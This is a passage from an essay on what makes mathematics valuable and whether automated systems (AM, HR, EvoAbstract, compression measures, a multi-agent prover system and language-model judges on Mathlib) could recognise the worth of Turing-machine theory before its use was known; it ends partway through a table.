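The same distinction applies to Turing machines. The judges of 1900 would have been right that the details of the definition were arbitrary, but giving the machine a second tape or a larger alphabet does not change what it can compute, and neither does replacing the definition with Church's or Post's. By contrast, *The Unreasonable Selectiveness of Mathematics*, an essay on why mathematics keeps proving useful, points out that a small change to the way the knight moves would make much of what people know about chess irrelevant.

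This stability is a mathematical reason to single out the functions that Turing machines can compute. The judges of 1900 could have discovered part of it by giving the machine a second tape. That discovery would not have been decisive for them, because some much weaker kinds of machine also have several equivalent definitions. Huntington could also have replied that people still have to decide to care about what stays the same when a definition changes.

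### Value as use

Peter Shor, who discovered how a quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly, commented on *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?*, a 2022 blog post by Peter Woit. Shor found it remarkable that an established theorem in one field often turns out to be exactly the tool another field needs. He guessed that this happens because the people in the first field have good taste, and he wondered whether it would continue if computers chose the directions of research. He added that some worthwhile research never leads to such connections, but that they were almost the only sure sign of worth he could think of.

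For Shor, then, use is a sign that research was worthwhile. A stronger view is that use makes mathematics valuable. In 1940 Hardy considered number theory remote from ordinary human activities, but in the 1970s cryptographers began to base codes on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. On the stronger view, Hardy had badly underestimated his own subject. On his own account, number theory was just as valuable before anybody had a practical use for it.

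*The Unreasonable Selectiveness of Mathematics* proposes an explanation for Shor's observation that doesn't assume mathematicians have foresight. It compares mathematics to a standard library, a collection of ready-made code that programmers share. A good library shortens many other programs, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Mathematicians whose results turn out to be useful in this way attract students and imitators, while other styles of work die out. After many generations, mathematicians have inherited good habits of choice, which they call taste, without necessarily knowing why those habits work.

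If taste develops this way, it should be most reliable for mathematics that resembles past successes, and the theory of Turing machines resembled little of the mathematics known in 1900. The evidence for taste is also one-sided, because people notice when an old theorem solves a new problem, but hardly anyone counts the theorems that never do.

Woit's post also quotes a 1947 essay in which John von Neumann warned that a mathematical subject that moves far from its origins in experience may split into "a multitude of insignificant branches". He thought neighbouring subjects with closer links to experience could prevent this, as could the influence of people with exceptionally good taste. An automated mathematician working alone for ten years would have neither safeguard unless somebody built one in.

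Anyone who equates value with use has to say when the use must happen. Boole's algebra had no engineering use until 1937. It had no value to engineers before then if only present use counts, but if eventual use counts, it had that value from the start and nobody could have known.

### Were the judges of 1900 wrong?

Suppose the judges declare the parcel worthless. Whether they are wrong depends on which account of value we use and, for two of the accounts, on whether later events count.

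| What makes mathematics valuable | Was the parcel valuable in 1900? | What could the judges have known? |
|---|---|---|
| People care about it now | No | Their own opinion, which settles the matter |
| People would care about it if they studied it and saw the later problems | Yes | Some of its appeal, after long study |
| Its ideas are general, deep and unexpected | Yes | The surprise of the universal machine, but few of the links to other mathematics |
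| People have a use for it now | No | That they had no use for it |
| People will eventually have a use for it | Yes | Almost nothing |

By Hardy's tests, the judges would have been wrong even if nobody had ever built a computer. The universal machine is unexpected, and it is general because it can imitate every Turing machine. The proof of the halting theorem is short and uses very simple tools, which Hardy would have liked. Depth is harder to assess, because the proof closely resembles Cantor's. But the theory turned out to have links with logic and with equations in whole numbers, and on Hardy's view those links already existed in 1900, although nobody had found them.

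People can be wrong about the value of mathematics without having judged it badly. Someone who throws away a lottery ticket before the draw may lose a fortune, but the decision was reasonable if the ticket looked like all the others. The judges of 1900 were in much the same position if value depends on eventual use. If Hardy is right, the value was already there to be seen, and they could have judged better by making more effort to understand the work.

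The second premise holds if people who learned the theory and met the problems it helps with would be glad to have it, even without Hardy's belief in an independent mathematical reality. This also fits the view in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* that how interesting a piece of mathematics is depends on which parts of the subject people have already explored. Turing machines could be of little interest to mathematicians in 1900 but of great interest to those in 1936. If the judges of 1900 destroyed the only copy of the theory, the later mathematicians would be worse off.

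Mathematics can have value that nobody recognises, unless value is just present opinion or present use. Few mathematicians talk as if it is. They say that Grassmann's contemporaries underrated him, which would make no sense if their opinion had determined what his work was worth at the time.

### A text that nobody has read

The philosopher James Owen Weatherall and the mathematician Jesse Wolfson offer a more direct challenge. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, they argue that an AI's mathematical writing contributes nothing until a mathematician engages with it. They say a proof has epistemic value if it is well suited to the roles that proofs play in mathematical practice, such as helping people understand a structure. Their argument has four main steps.

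1. A proof can be correct without having this value. The theorem must also interest mathematicians in some field, and it may fail to do so because it is trivial or because it concerns structures with no real connection to the rest of mathematics.
2. An incorrect argument can have a great deal of value. Henri Poincaré made many errors in the papers that founded algebraic topology, which uses algebra to study shapes. One was a false claim about how to recognise the three-dimensional counterpart of a sphere. It led him to the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians worked on for about a century.
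3. The value must therefore come from the activity of posing questions, trying out definitions and correcting mistakes, rather than from the finished text.
4. An AI could produce text that looks just like a mathematician's without taking part in this activity. The text is "essentially sterile", and any contribution comes from what a mathematician does in response to it.

Weatherall and Wolfson would object even to an AI that predicted mathematicians' interests accurately. Those interests change as the subject develops, so predictions based on a fixed group of people would miss some of the changes. Regular feedback from mathematicians could fix that, but Weatherall and Wolfson think the AI would still state and prove its theorems for the wrong reasons, because its ideas would not have grown out of a deepening understanding of earlier ones.

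Their own definition suggests a reply. Something can be well suited to a role before it has played it, as a vaccine in a freezer is well suited to preventing a disease. Imagine two computer files that nobody has opened. One contains the theory of Turing machines, with an explanation, and the other contains a million sums. Neither has contributed anything to mathematics yet, but they already differ, because a mathematician who opened them would learn a great deal from the first and nothing from the second.

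Venkatesh compares the axioms for a group to a spore, which is compact, complete and in a sense lifeless until a listener's mental effort revives it. Even a lifeless spore differs from a grain of sand, because it can be revived. If Chevalier had burned Galois's manuscripts while no mathematician was using them, most people would say that he had destroyed something already valuable, not just something that might have become valuable later.

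Weatherall and Wolfson could accept much of this. A reviewer asked them whether a well-written AI proof of a hard conjecture would be worth more than the work of a lone genius who never shared it. They agreed, but only because the AI proof could stimulate other mathematicians. That is enough for the second premise, which is only that some unread theories would reward the people who engaged with them. Weatherall and Wolfson give no reason to think otherwise.

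Weatherall and Wolfson's objection about wrong reasons is less convincing. Poincaré's false claim advanced mathematics because of what he and others later did with it. A true theorem that a machine had produced for no good reason could advance mathematics in the same way. They might answer that Poincaré's readers could see what he was trying to understand and continue from there, while a theorem without such a history gives readers less to work with. But that only makes the theorem harder to use, and a good explanation could make it easier.

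### Learning people's standards

In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, a talk to the London Mathematical Society about his design for a computer, Turing said that a machine needs contact with people to learn their standards. This was a plea for fair treatment. Human mathematicians go through a long training, and he thought it unreasonable to expect a machine to do as well without one. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited a collection of Turing's papers, calls the talk the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence.

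If people assign mathematics its value, a machine needs contact with people because it has no other way to find out what is valuable. If the value lies in the mathematics itself, a beginner should still follow human standards, but those standards can be mistaken, and a machine that adapted to them completely would share the mistakes.

People can also adapt. Weatherall and Wolfson imagine an AI that develops a body of new theorems and then teaches it through textbooks, video lectures and question-and-answer sessions. They accept that this could help, as a good human teacher does. Mathematicians who took such a course might learn the standards by which the theory is good, much as Jordan did by spending years on Galois's work. But they could not study every theory a machine produced, so somebody would have to choose which ones to study before knowing what they were worth.

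## Formulas for interestingness, tried on the Turing machine

Designers of concept-inventing programs have had this problem since the 1970s, because such programs can build far more definitions than they have time to explore. The designers therefore wrote rules or formulas to estimate how interesting a new concept is. Colton, Bundy and Walsh's *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery* surveys five of these programs and explains why the estimates are difficult. A program usually has to score a concept as soon as it invents it, whereas mathematicians may not find out how interesting the concept is until much later.

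The Turing machine is an extreme case of this delay, so it is a good test of the formulas. Nobody has run these programs on the parcel of 1900, so the likely scores below are inferences from how each formula works.

### AM and the interest that its user supplied

Douglas Lenat wrote the program AM in the mid-1970s. It started with 115 elementary concepts, such as sets. It kept a list of up to 4,000 possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept or inventing a special case of it, and always did the one with the highest score. AM rediscovered prime numbers and highly composite numbers, which have more divisors than any smaller number. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

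The scores came from some of AM's 242 rules of thumb. Three of these, as Colton and colleagues paraphrase them, bear directly on the parcel:

- A concept is dull if several attempts have produced few examples of it.
- A conjecture that something does not exist is interesting.
- A concept is more interesting if the program has derived it in more than one way.

The first rule would have counted against the universal machine. Hardly any short rule tables are universal, so a program searching at random would probably have found no examples. The second would have favoured the halting theorem, which states that a certain machine does not exist, but it would have equally favoured the theorem that there is no even prime above 2. The third would have favoured the computable functions, which Turing, Church and Post each defined differently, provided AM had come across at least two of the definitions.

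AM also had help from its user, who could interrupt at any time and mark a concept as interesting by naming it. Of the 43 rules for scoring concepts, 33 passed on interest from elsewhere, so naming a concept led AM to spend time on related ideas. Lenat wrote that users could "kick AM in one direction or another", and that the best runs depended on a human developer. Some of the good judgement in AM's results therefore came from the user. A user in 1900 would have named concepts from number theory or geometry.

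Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna criticised both AM's methods and the accuracy of Lenat's account of them, and Lenat published a reply. In 1984 he and John Seely Brown suggested another reason for AM's success. AM stored its concepts as short programs in Lisp, whose basic operations resemble those of elementary mathematics, so a small change to a program often produced a meaningful concept. This advantage faded as the programs grew longer.

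### HR and the refactorable numbers

Simon Colton developed a program called HR, after Hardy and Ramanujan, at the University of Edinburgh in the late 1990s. HR relied on a few production rules, which are general ways of turning old concepts into new ones. Three such rules are enough to get from the relation "k divides n" to a concept for which HR became known:

1. Count the values of k that divide n. This gives the number of divisors of n, which is 6 when n is 12.
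2. Combine this count with division, to get "the number of divisors of n divides m".
3. Set m equal to n.

The result is a number that is divisible by the number of divisors it has. Colton called these numbers refactorable. The first few are 1, 2, 8, 9, 12, 18 and 24. There are infinitely many, because if p is prime then p<sup>p−1</sup> has p divisors. Every odd one is a square, because its number of divisors must also be odd, which is true only of squares.

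Colton later learned that Curtis Cooper and Robert Kennedy had studied the same numbers in 1990, so HR had found a concept that people had already thought worth a paper. But refactorable numbers have not helped much with other problems, so they are a topic in recreational mathematics. Hardy would probably have put them with 8712 and 9801, which are multiples of their own reversals.

A good measure of interestingness should therefore rank prime numbers far above refactorable ones. HR had several simple measures, and *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* gives formulas for five of them. Here they are for the two concepts, just after a program has built each one from divisibility.

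| Measure | What it depends on | Primes | Refactorable numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsimony | 1 divided by the number of inputs and outputs | Same | Same |
| Comprehensibility | 1 divided by the number of construction steps | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Applicability | Share of known cases that are examples (here, the numbers from 1 to 100) | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Productivity | Share of known concepts built from this one | 0 | 0 |
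| Novelty | How many known concepts have the same examples | Same, if neither has a duplicate | Same, if neither has a duplicate |

Primes score only slightly higher. Productivity is the score that could eventually separate the two, but it is zero for every new concept.

The Turing machine would do worse than either. Its definition takes many more steps to construct, and a statement such as "machine M halts on input w" has two inputs instead of one. Only novelty would count in its favour, and any strange definition can be novel.

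Colton and colleagues found six considerations behind the scores given by the programs they surveyed: whether examples support a conjecture, and how novel, surprising, widely applicable, complex and useful for the user's task a result is. Usefulness for the task would have favoured the theory of Turing machines in 1930, when a user could have set the Entscheidungsproblem as the task, but not in 1900, when nobody could have set it.

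### Learning a score by rediscovering a textbook

HR's designers guessed at its measures of interestingness. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* describes EvoAbstract, a method that searches for better ones. EvoAbstract uses FERMAT, an environment in which a program builds concepts and conjectures by rules like HR's and sends the conjectures to an automatic prover.

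1. A language model writes short Python programs that score concepts, using facts such as how many examples a concept has and how the system built it.
2. Each scoring program guides exploration in FERMAT for a minute at a time.
3. The scoring program earns a point whenever the exploration reaches an item on a hidden list of known concepts and theorems. The list for number theory has 180 items based on an introductory textbook. Another list has 67 items about the finite field with 27 elements.
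4. The language model sees the best scoring programs and writes new ones based on them.
5. Every eight rounds, a language model also picks out useful pieces of code from the successful programs and stores them for reuse.

An earlier method, FunSearch, lacks the fifth step. The experiment compared both methods with HR's measures from three starting points. Each score is the average number of listed items found in a minute.

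| Measure guiding the search | Start: zero and "add one" | Start: basic arithmetic | Start: field with 27 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Novelty | 4.50 | 5.14 | 2.26 |
| Applicability | 4.95 | 5.71 | 2.89 |
| Comprehensibility | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| HR's measures, equally weighted | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

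The learned measures did much better than HR's, especially when starting from basic arithmetic, where the exploration found powers and prime numbers. Storing code did not clearly help. EvoAbstract beat FunSearch from only one starting point, and by far less than its own results varied between runs. But some of the best learned measures rated equality so highly that the exploration filled up with empty statements about it.

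Comprehensibility performed best among HR's own measures. It favours concepts that take few steps to build, which makes sense when the target is an introductory textbook but would count against Turing machines.

A more basic problem is that the reward counts a concept as interesting if it is on the list, and a list compiled in 1900 would not have included Turing machines. A measure trained on that list might still have scored them highly, because it would use a concept's general features rather than its name. But the training would not have rewarded it for doing so.

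FERMAT's rules could express halting quite easily if given a function that carries out one step of a Turing machine. One rule repeats a function n times, and another expresses that a suitable n exists. Building the step function from zero and "add one" would take a long series of constructions, and the exploration would have to choose the right one each time.

Even then, applicability could give a misleading score. Running a machine can confirm that it halts, but not that it runs forever. FERMAT leaves out any case that neither a run nor its prover can settle, so most of the confirmed cases could be machines that halt. The concept would then score close to 1 for a reason unrelated to its value.

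### Counting the words that a definition saves

*Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (Bengio et al., 2024) seeks an objective that doesn't need a list of theorems humans like. Its hypothesis is that a good collection of theorems compresses mathematics, meaning that the collection is short and many other provable statements can be derived from it in a few steps. Joining a hundred theorems with "and" doesn't improve the collection, because the combined theorem is about as long as the hundred separate ones. Nor does adding an ugly variant of a known theorem, unless the variant is shorter or puts more statements within a few steps.

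Definitions can also compress mathematics by shortening the statements that use them. Barkeshli and colleagues give a formula for this, borrowed from research on writing programs automatically. It starts with the length of some body of mathematics without the definition, then subtracts the length after rewriting with the definition and the length of the definition itself.

For example, without the word "prime" we would have to write "whole number greater than 1 with no divisors except 1 and itself", which is 12 words. Each use of the word therefore saves 11. Consider three theorems:

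- There is no largest prime.
- Every whole number greater than 1 is a product of one or more primes.
- Every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes.

Together they save 33 words. The definition takes 16 words ("A prime is a" and the 12 above), so the net saving is 17. With only the first theorem, the net saving would be 11 − 16 = −5, so the definition would make the text longer.

Refactorable numbers can also pass this test. "Refactorable number" replaces the nine words "whole number divisible by the number of its divisors", which saves seven words each time, and the definition takes 14 words. Three theorems about refactorable numbers are enough for a net saving of seven words. Any concept can get a positive score this way if somebody proves enough theorems about it.

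The score therefore depends on which body of mathematics we measure. The parcel's theorems mention Turing machines repeatedly, and the full definition takes a paragraph, so stating it once saves a lot of space within the parcel. In the rest of the mathematics of 1900 it saves none, so its score is minus its own length. A system that measured only existing mathematics would have discarded the definition, while one that measured each new theory by itself would have kept it along with many worthless definitions.

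Bengio and Whitammer's full objective covers all provable statements, including ones nobody has proved yet. By that standard, Turing machines might have scored well even in 1900, because the definition would later shorten many arguments in logic and about equations. But they accept that the full objective would take too much computation. One substitute they suggest is to look at how, and how often, people use a theorem, which brings back the problem with productivity.

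### Ratios measured on Mathlib

*Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) argues that compressibility distinguishes the mathematics people value from the rest of formal mathematics. It compares definitions to the decimal system. Writing 365 as a row of strokes takes 365 symbols, but with names for ten and a hundred it takes 14 (three hundreds, six tens and five ones). A few more names let us write much larger numbers compactly.

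Most strings of symbols do not shorten in this way. Even a two-letter alphabet has 2<sup>n</sup> strings of n letters, and a short list of named pieces cannot cover them all efficiently. Aksenov and colleagues proved that when the order of symbols matters and there are no other rules, names can greatly extend a writer's reach only if the number of names grows almost as fast as the number of strings.

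They then examined a version of Mathlib from October 2025 with about 460,000 entries. For each entry, they compared its length as people wrote it with its length after replacing definitions with their contents until only basic terms remained. Entries about 300 layers of definitions deep were still typically 50 to 120 tokens long as written, whereas the expanded length roughly doubled with each layer. The longest entry expanded to about 10<sup>104</sup> basic terms.

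This fits the comparison with decimals. But people organised Mathlib to make definitions reusable, and any well-organised library would probably have many layers. The data are therefore weaker evidence that compressibility makes mathematics interesting.

Aksenov and colleagues propose two scores for an individual entry:

- Reductive compression is its expanded length divided by its written length.
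- Deductive compression is the written length of its proof divided by the written length of its statement.

The first formula gives a high score to anything built on many layers of definitions. One routine abbreviation in Mathlib is seven tokens long and expands to about 10<sup>48</sup> terms. The definition of a Turing machine needs little more than finite sets and functions, so its score would be modest. Aksenov and colleagues warn that this measure could bias a system towards abstraction for its own sake.

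The second score is high for short statements with long proofs, such as Fermat's Last Theorem. The universal machine theorem should score fairly well, since a full proof has to include the machine's rule table. But the halting theorem would score badly, because its proof has only five short steps. Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes would score badly for the same reason. Hardy admired such proofs for their economy, which lowers this ratio.

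Turing machines also provide a way to cheat. Let BB(n) be the largest number of steps that any n-state, two-symbol machine can take before halting when started on a blank tape. BB(n) grows faster than any function that a machine can compute. The theorem that a certain formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than BB(n) symbols is short to state, but Pavel Pudlák showed that any proof of it within that system must be at least roughly the square root of BB(n) symbols long. The ratio of proof length to statement length is therefore gigantic, yet anyone can produce more such theorems by changing n, and few people would care about them individually.

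To deal with this, Aksenov and colleagues suggest adapting PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages. Their version would rank an entry by how often a reader visits it, if the reader usually moves from an entry to something it depends on but sometimes jumps to a random entry, with a preference for those that score well on compression. This would demote isolated curiosities, but in 1900 nothing outside the parcel depended on the theory of Turing machines. The reader could have reached the theory only by jumping, so its rank would have depended mainly on the two flawed ratios. Aksenov and colleagues also leave open how well any of these scores match human judgement.

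### The questions that a concept opens

Asvin G. thinks compression misses the main reason to value a concept. He accepts that a good set of concepts allows short descriptions of solutions. But a concept can also open up questions that nobody could sensibly have asked before, and he believes this determines how much mathematics it creates.

His example is the distribution of the primes. Carl Friedrich Gauss counted them in tables and noticed that near a large number X, about one number in log X is prime. Bernhard Riemann then studied the primes through the zeta function, 1 + 1/2<sup>s</sup> + 1/3<sup>s</sup> + …, extended to complex values of s. The function did more than summarise Gauss's tables, because it let mathematicians ask where it is zero. That question would be very awkward to state in terms of primes alone, and its answer determines how accurate Gauss's estimate is.

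Asvin G. instead proposes judging a concept by how much information it lets a mathematician gain per unit of search, where information means a change in belief. If checking a special case raises someone's confidence in a conjecture from 50% to 95%, that person has learned a lot, even though the calculation could have had only one result. He does not give a formula, but by one standard measure, relative entropy, the change is about 0.7 bits, compared with 1 bit for settling the question. One failed attempt to cover the damaged chessboard with dominoes would give a tiny fraction of a bit, while colouring the squares settles the question at once.

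He lists five properties that help a concept do this:

- One step with the concept replaces many steps without it.
- It works for a whole family of problems.
- It breaks a hard problem into parts that people can check separately.
- It opens new questions.
- It reveals a shared structure in different fields.

Turing machines clearly have the first two properties. A logician who tried to refute proposed decision procedures one at a time would never finish, but the halting theorem rules out every machine at once. However, this gain in information is about questions the judges of 1900 were not asking, so it would have been small for them. They also could not have seen most of the links with other fields.

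They could have seen some of the new questions. Even without a computer, anyone who understands the definition can ask how long a machine with n states can run before halting, how few states a universal machine needs, or whether a machine can determine if two others always give the same results. But refactorable numbers also raise questions, such as how often two of them are consecutive, so counting questions would not distinguish the two concepts. A judge would have to estimate how much further mathematics the answers might lead to, and Asvin G. does not explain how to calculate that.

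### A system that does not score its concepts

Another of Asvin G.'s examples is a formula about surfaces. If you divide a surface into triangles, with V corners, E edges and F triangles, then V − E + F is 2 for anything shaped like a sphere and 0 for a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Explaining the difference eventually led mathematicians to Betti numbers, which count features such as independent loops. The Betti number that counts loops is 0 for a sphere and 2 for a torus, where one loop goes round the hole and the other round the tube.

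*Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* tests whether a program can find these ideas again without a formula for interestingness. The program sees tables of numbers that describe spheres and tori, and it has some elementary linear algebra. It has three parts:

- A conjecturer fits statements to the data.
- A sceptic changes which surfaces the conjecturer can see, and so can confront it with counterexamples.
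- A prover tries to prove each statement.

The conjecturer gets its main reward when the prover proves a statement that is not obviously trivial, and a small reward for longer statements. The sceptic loses when the conjecturer wins. There is no reward for using Betti numbers, so the conjecturer uses them only if they help it reach provable statements.

In 750 attempts, fitting statements to the data without this training never produced the Betti number for loops. The full system used it in 5.67% of its statements. Removing the rewards for provable statements lowered this rate to 3.24%, and removing the sceptic lowered it to 4.63%. The full system also produced a proved statement linking the Betti numbers to V − E + F.

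This is encouraging, because Betti numbers were useful inside the system before anyone had an outside use for them. But people had done much of the preparation. They chose surfaces whose Betti numbers differed, and supplied quantities that give each Betti number with a single subtraction. Lisp gave AM a similar advantage.

Language models did poorly on a related test, in which they received the same data without labels and had to produce a formula they found mathematically interesting. Over six versions of the prompt, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the topology in 12 of 60 attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra in none, though both had certainly met the ideas in training. With a strong hint about "invariants of shape", Fable succeeded ten times out of ten and Astra once. The test was somewhat unfair, because a typical answer from Astra was correct for every row but counted as a failure for not mentioning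 topology. Even so, it resembles the version of the parcel that contains only bare code, and it shows that a model can know a theory well and still not recognise it without its usual names.

A researcher could try this system on Turing machines by giving it rule tables and a record of which machines halted. The conjecturer would look for a formula that predicts halting, and the sceptic could always find machines for which it fails. The system might prove useful facts about small families of machines. But the deepest fact is that no computable test works for all machines, and the conjecturer gets no reward for failing. Asvin G. believes that repeated failure often leads mathematicians to look for a new concept. A system could also reward attempts to prove that a task is impossible.

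### Which scores could favour an unused definition

To be useful here, a measure would have to give Turing machines a good score in 1900 and refactorable numbers a lower one.

| Basis of the score | Turing machines in 1900 | Refactorable numbers when new |
|---|---|---|
| Few construction steps | Low | High |
| Other concepts already built on it | None | None |
| Words saved in existing mathematics | None | None |
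| Words saved in its own theorems | Many | Some |
| Long proofs of short statements | Mixed | Low |
| Surprise | High for the universal machine | Low |
| Different definitions lead to the same concept | Yes | Apparently not |

Surprise is one of the more promising formulas. Bengio and Whitammer suggest asking a system how likely a statement is before it sees the proof. If the system gives a probability P to a statement that turns out to be true, the surprise is −log<sub>2</sub> P bits. Suppose that in 1900 a system gave the claim that a single machine can imitate all others a one in sixteen chance of being true. A proof would then carry 4 bits of surprise, whether or not anyone had a use for it. The sum of two five-digit numbers would carry almost none, because the system could work it out in advance.

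Surprise alone is not enough to make a fact interesting. Learning whether the billionth digit of π is even gives about 1 bit of surprise to a system that cannot calculate it, and there are endless such facts. Each is about a single digit, while the universal machine theorem covers every Turing machine.

AM's rule about deriving a concept in more than one way may be the most useful addition. In 1900, a program with a prover could have proved that a second tape does not change what Turing machines can compute, without knowing anything about computers or the Entscheidungsproblem. By contrast, changing the definition of refactorable numbers to count only prime divisors would give a different set of numbers. For example, 6 would qualify because it is divisible by 2, its number of prime divisors, but it is not refactorable because it is not divisible by 4, its total number of divisors.

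Some weaker kinds of machine would also pass this test, such as those that can only read their input once from left to right. Programmers now use that kind to search text, so keeping it would not have been a mistake. Other concepts that pass may be worthless, and nobody has counted them.

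## What the data show about human and language-model judges

The designers of AM and HR decided for themselves what makes a concept interesting. A researcher can instead start from the results that mathematicians have singled out and look for what they have in common. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, did this with Mathlib and compared his findings with a language model's ratings. He wanted to know whether a judge could tell which results people value from the results alone, before anyone had used them.

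### Scoring theorems that people singled out

Gangloff took 237,115 theorems from Mathlib, leaving out most of those that Lean generates automatically. Mathematicians have singled out a small share of them in three ways:

- Main results: the notes at the top of a file often list its main results, and 3,205 theorems appear in such notes.
- Curated lists: contributors keep four lists of important theorems alongside Mathlib, including a well-known list of 100 theorems and an undergraduate curriculum. Together they point to 414 theorems.
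- Names: the comment attached to a theorem may call it by a name, such as Fermat's little theorem. This is true of 1,684 theorems.

These groups barely overlap. If you combine any two of them, only 3% to 10% of the theorems belong to both.

He then measured 15 ex-ante features of each theorem, meaning properties that anyone can measure as soon as the theorem has a proof. Some describe the statement, such as its length, its number of hypotheses, and how improbable a language model finds its wording. Others describe the proof. They include the longest chain of earlier results beneath the theorem, and the length of the proof divided by the length of the statement. Another is how widely the proof's ingredients are spread over different subfields. If a fraction p<sub>k</sub> of the ingredients comes from subfield k, the spread is

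H = −(the sum, over all k, of p<sub>k</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>k</sub>).

A proof that uses only algebra scores 0, and one that uses algebra and topology equally scores 1.

A theorem's overall score is a weighted sum of its features, each expressed as a percentile within its subfield. A program chose the weights that best separated the singled-out theorems from the rest in four-fifths of the data, and Gangloff tested them on the remaining fifth. For comparison, he used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a language model from 2024, as a judge. He gave it each statement without its name and asked it to rate the result's significance from 0 for a routine lemma to 9 for a famous landmark.

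The measure of success is AUROC. Each comparison pairs a theorem that people singled out with one they did not, both from the same subfield. AUROC is the share of pairs in which the singled-out theorem has the higher score, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Basis of the ranking | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length divided by statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
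| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| All ex-ante features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language-model judge, statement only | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Ex-ante features and judge together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The features together predicted people's choices better than any single one, and adding the judge improved the predictions further. So people's choices are fairly predictable from what is on the page. But a score of 0.783 means that, on average, a main result ranks below about 22% of the theorems that nobody listed. In a subfield with 10,000 unlisted theorems, about 2,200 would rank above it.

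### A shared taste, and what it rewards

Gangloff also fitted one set of weights to all three groups at once, to see how much of the taste behind these choices the groups share. For main results, the shared weights gave an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.783 for weights adjusted to that group. Guessing gives 0.5, so the shared weights achieved 91% of the adjusted weights' improvement over guessing (0.258 of 0.283). The figure was 99% for curated lists and 98% for named theorems.

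Weights fitted to a single subfield did slightly worse than weights fitted to all subfields together, so this comparison gives no evidence that algebraists, for example, value different things from probabilists. Small differences could still exist, because each subfield has less data, which makes its weights less reliable.

People's tastes differ in stable ways, but not by much. Gangloff looked at which results 500 prolific authors chose to state in the introductions to their research papers. He split each author's papers into two halves and measured how the choices in each half departed from the average. The correlation between the two halves was between 0.15 and 0.27, depending on the method, compared with 0.01 for halves from two different authors.

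The shared weights favour theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements and rest on a deep chain of results from several subfields. They also favour novelty and fully stated hypotheses. The halting theorem, with its short proof, would score badly on the main features, and the universal machine theorem would probably score better.

### What the language model knows

The judge in the table received only the theorems' statements, while many of the features come from proofs. To make the comparison fairer, Gangloff gave the judge both statements and proofs for about 24,000 theorems. The judge then did about as well as the features on main results and named theorems, and better on curated lists (0.820 against 0.775).

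The judge had about the same lead on every list, and it trailed the features on named theorems. If it had only memorised famous statements, it should have had its largest lead on the lists of landmark theorems and none on the undergraduate curriculum, and it should also have led on named theorems. Gangloff concludes that the judge has learned the canon, meaning the results that mathematicians teach, survey and list. The evidence is indirect, but this explanation fits the results better than memorisation of individual statements does.

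Knowledge of the canon is knowledge about mathematicians, and it would not have helped with the parcel of 1900. The canon of that year contained nothing about computation, so a judge that relied on it might even have counted that against the theory. A second language model might not help much either. Gangloff tried a larger model from another company, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the first model's. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may be better judges.

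### Predicting later choices

Mathematicians had admired many of these theorems for decades before anybody added them to Mathlib, so a model might pick them out by their reputation without being able to pick out something new. Gangloff therefore also tested whether models could predict choices that people had not yet made.

Gangloff reconstructed Mathlib as of four dates in 2024 and 2025, trained the weights on the curated lists from each date, and ranked the theorems not yet on them. In identifying the theorems that contributors later added, the weights achieved an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.85 and the judge 0.85 to 0.89. However, the additions included classics such as the Erdős–Ko–Rado theorem, which dates from 1961. He accepts that this is more a forecast of what curators will eventually add than of where research will go.

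Citations are a harder test, because they show which results other researchers went on to mention. In 4,244 papers, Gangloff compared the numbered results that later papers cited with those they did not. The features scored 0.569, the judge 0.591 and the two together 0.601. The authors' own choices, namely whether they called a result a theorem or a lemma and whether they put it in the introduction, scored higher, at 0.625. Adding the features and the judge to these choices raised the score by 0.025. The models therefore added some information that the authors' choices left out, but this was a small improvement on a weak prediction.

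The judge could identify which results a paper's authors emphasised without having been trained on the paper. It scored 0.702 on 1,418 papers posted after the models' release, slightly above its 0.674 on older papers in the same fields.

A model trained on past choices can therefore predict later ones to some extent, if similar people make them soon afterwards. Predictions in the curated-list test extended at most two and a half years ahead, whereas the parcel arrived 36 years before Turing's paper.

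### Why later use matters for definitions

When Gangloff added measures of how often later proofs use a theorem to the ex-ante features, the AUROC changed by no more than 0.003 for any of the three groups, although one might expect later use to be the best sign of a theorem's value. By themselves, these measures reached an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.63.

Mathlib's structure helps explain this. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng et al., 2026) maps the library as a network of 308,129 entries, with 8.4 million links from entries to the ones they use. One of the most heavily used theorems, that if a = b and b = c then a = c, has 58,686 uses. The Chinese remainder theorem, a classic of number theory, is not among the 100 most used entries. Lean inserts 74.2% of the links automatically, so many of the counts reflect how the software works.

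At the other extreme, 109,088 of the 243,725 theorems in the network, or 44.8%, have no uses in the library. Some are automatic copies that restate a fact about multiplication as a fact about addition. But contributors can also choose to label a result "theorem" or "lemma", two labels that work the same way in Lean, and 37% of the results they labelled "theorem" have no uses. On average the "theorems" have 5.16 uses and the "lemmas" 3.52, so importance and use are only loosely related. A famous theorem may be the final result in a line of work, and people value it for what they learn from its statement and proof.

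A definition adds no new fact and has no proof. Mathlib's notes list main definitions as well as main results, and Gangloff repeated his test on 2,735 of these main definitions, out of 43,306 definitions overall.

| Basis of the ranking | Main results | Main definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Ex-ante features | 0.783 | 0.609 |
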